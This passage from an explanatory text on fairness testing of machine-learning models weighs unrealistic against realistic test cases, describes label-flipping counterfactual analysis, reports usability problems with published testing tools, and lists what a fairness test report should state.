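Real inputs also change, and a live system may have to decide on a record that contains a typing error. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who worked on four AI projects at a South American software company, and several said they had not thoroughly tested how their models would respond to extreme changes in the data. Unrealistic test cases could expose some failures on such data early.

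The first argument against using unrealistic test cases is that following up each result takes time. Some interviewees said that pressure for quick results had kept them from investigating bias in depth. A team with little time may spend it on test cases describing people who will never apply. de Souza Santos and colleagues also note that changing sensitive attributes can produce unrealistic tests and false positives. Retraining on those records may change the model's behaviour mainly for applicants who don't exist, with little effect on its decisions about real ones.

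The fault may lie in the training labels rather than in how the model handles the protected attribute. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for decisions that depend on possibly biased labels. They change a few labels, retrain the network, and check whether its decision for a particular person changes. With 10,000 training records and ten labels to change, there are 2.74 × 10³³ possible datasets, so they start with the labels likely to have the most influence and with records that activate similar neurons to the person's own. The method can reveal a dependence on the labels even when changing the person's sex does not change the decision, but it does not show that the labels are wrong.

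The two sides partly disagree about what a test is meant to prove. An unrealistic pair can prove that the model uses a protected attribute, but not that this affects any applicant. A tester who finds such a pair can run the same check on the most similar real records. If some of them also fail, the fault affects plausible people and deserves priority. If none do, the model still has a fault, but the pair is a poor example for retraining.

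### What a test report should state

Published tools are often hard to use. Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *From Literature to Practice*, tried 41 fairness testing tools and could install and use only five within two hours. Themis, Aequitas, ExpGA, ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE were among the tools that failed this test. Common obstacles included outdated dependencies, broken links and missing instructions. The people de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed mostly relied on improvised methods and complained of a lack of suitable tools and metrics. Their projects included facial recognition and sign language translation, so teams that build loan or hiring models may work differently.

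Without standard tools, readers depend on the tester to explain how the results came about. A report should cover at least these points:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The version tested, its accuracy, and any repair or quantization |
| Access | Whether the tester used weights, scores or decisions only, and whether they had the training data |
| Seeds | Where the seeds came from, how many there were, and how many were already discriminatory |
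| Budget | Time, queries, starting points, and attempts around each one |
| Duplicates | The number of distinct records tried and distinct instances found |
| Realism measure | The score, the reference data, and the score of real discriminatory records |
| Validity rules | The rules, and how many generated and real records break them |
| Pairs | Whether the tester used plain flips, adjusted counterparts or real people |

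*TabChange* requires that a change in the outcome be attributable to the protected attribute, so for adjusted pairs the report should also list which attributes changed and how often.

The number of discriminatory instances a program finds is not very informative by itself. A more useful report would read: "Starting from 1,000 real records and using plain flips, the program found 50,000 distinct discriminatory instances near 300 of those records. In 60% of the pairs, both records satisfied our rules. In a separate random sample of 1,000 recent applicants, changing the recorded sex changed the decision for 40."
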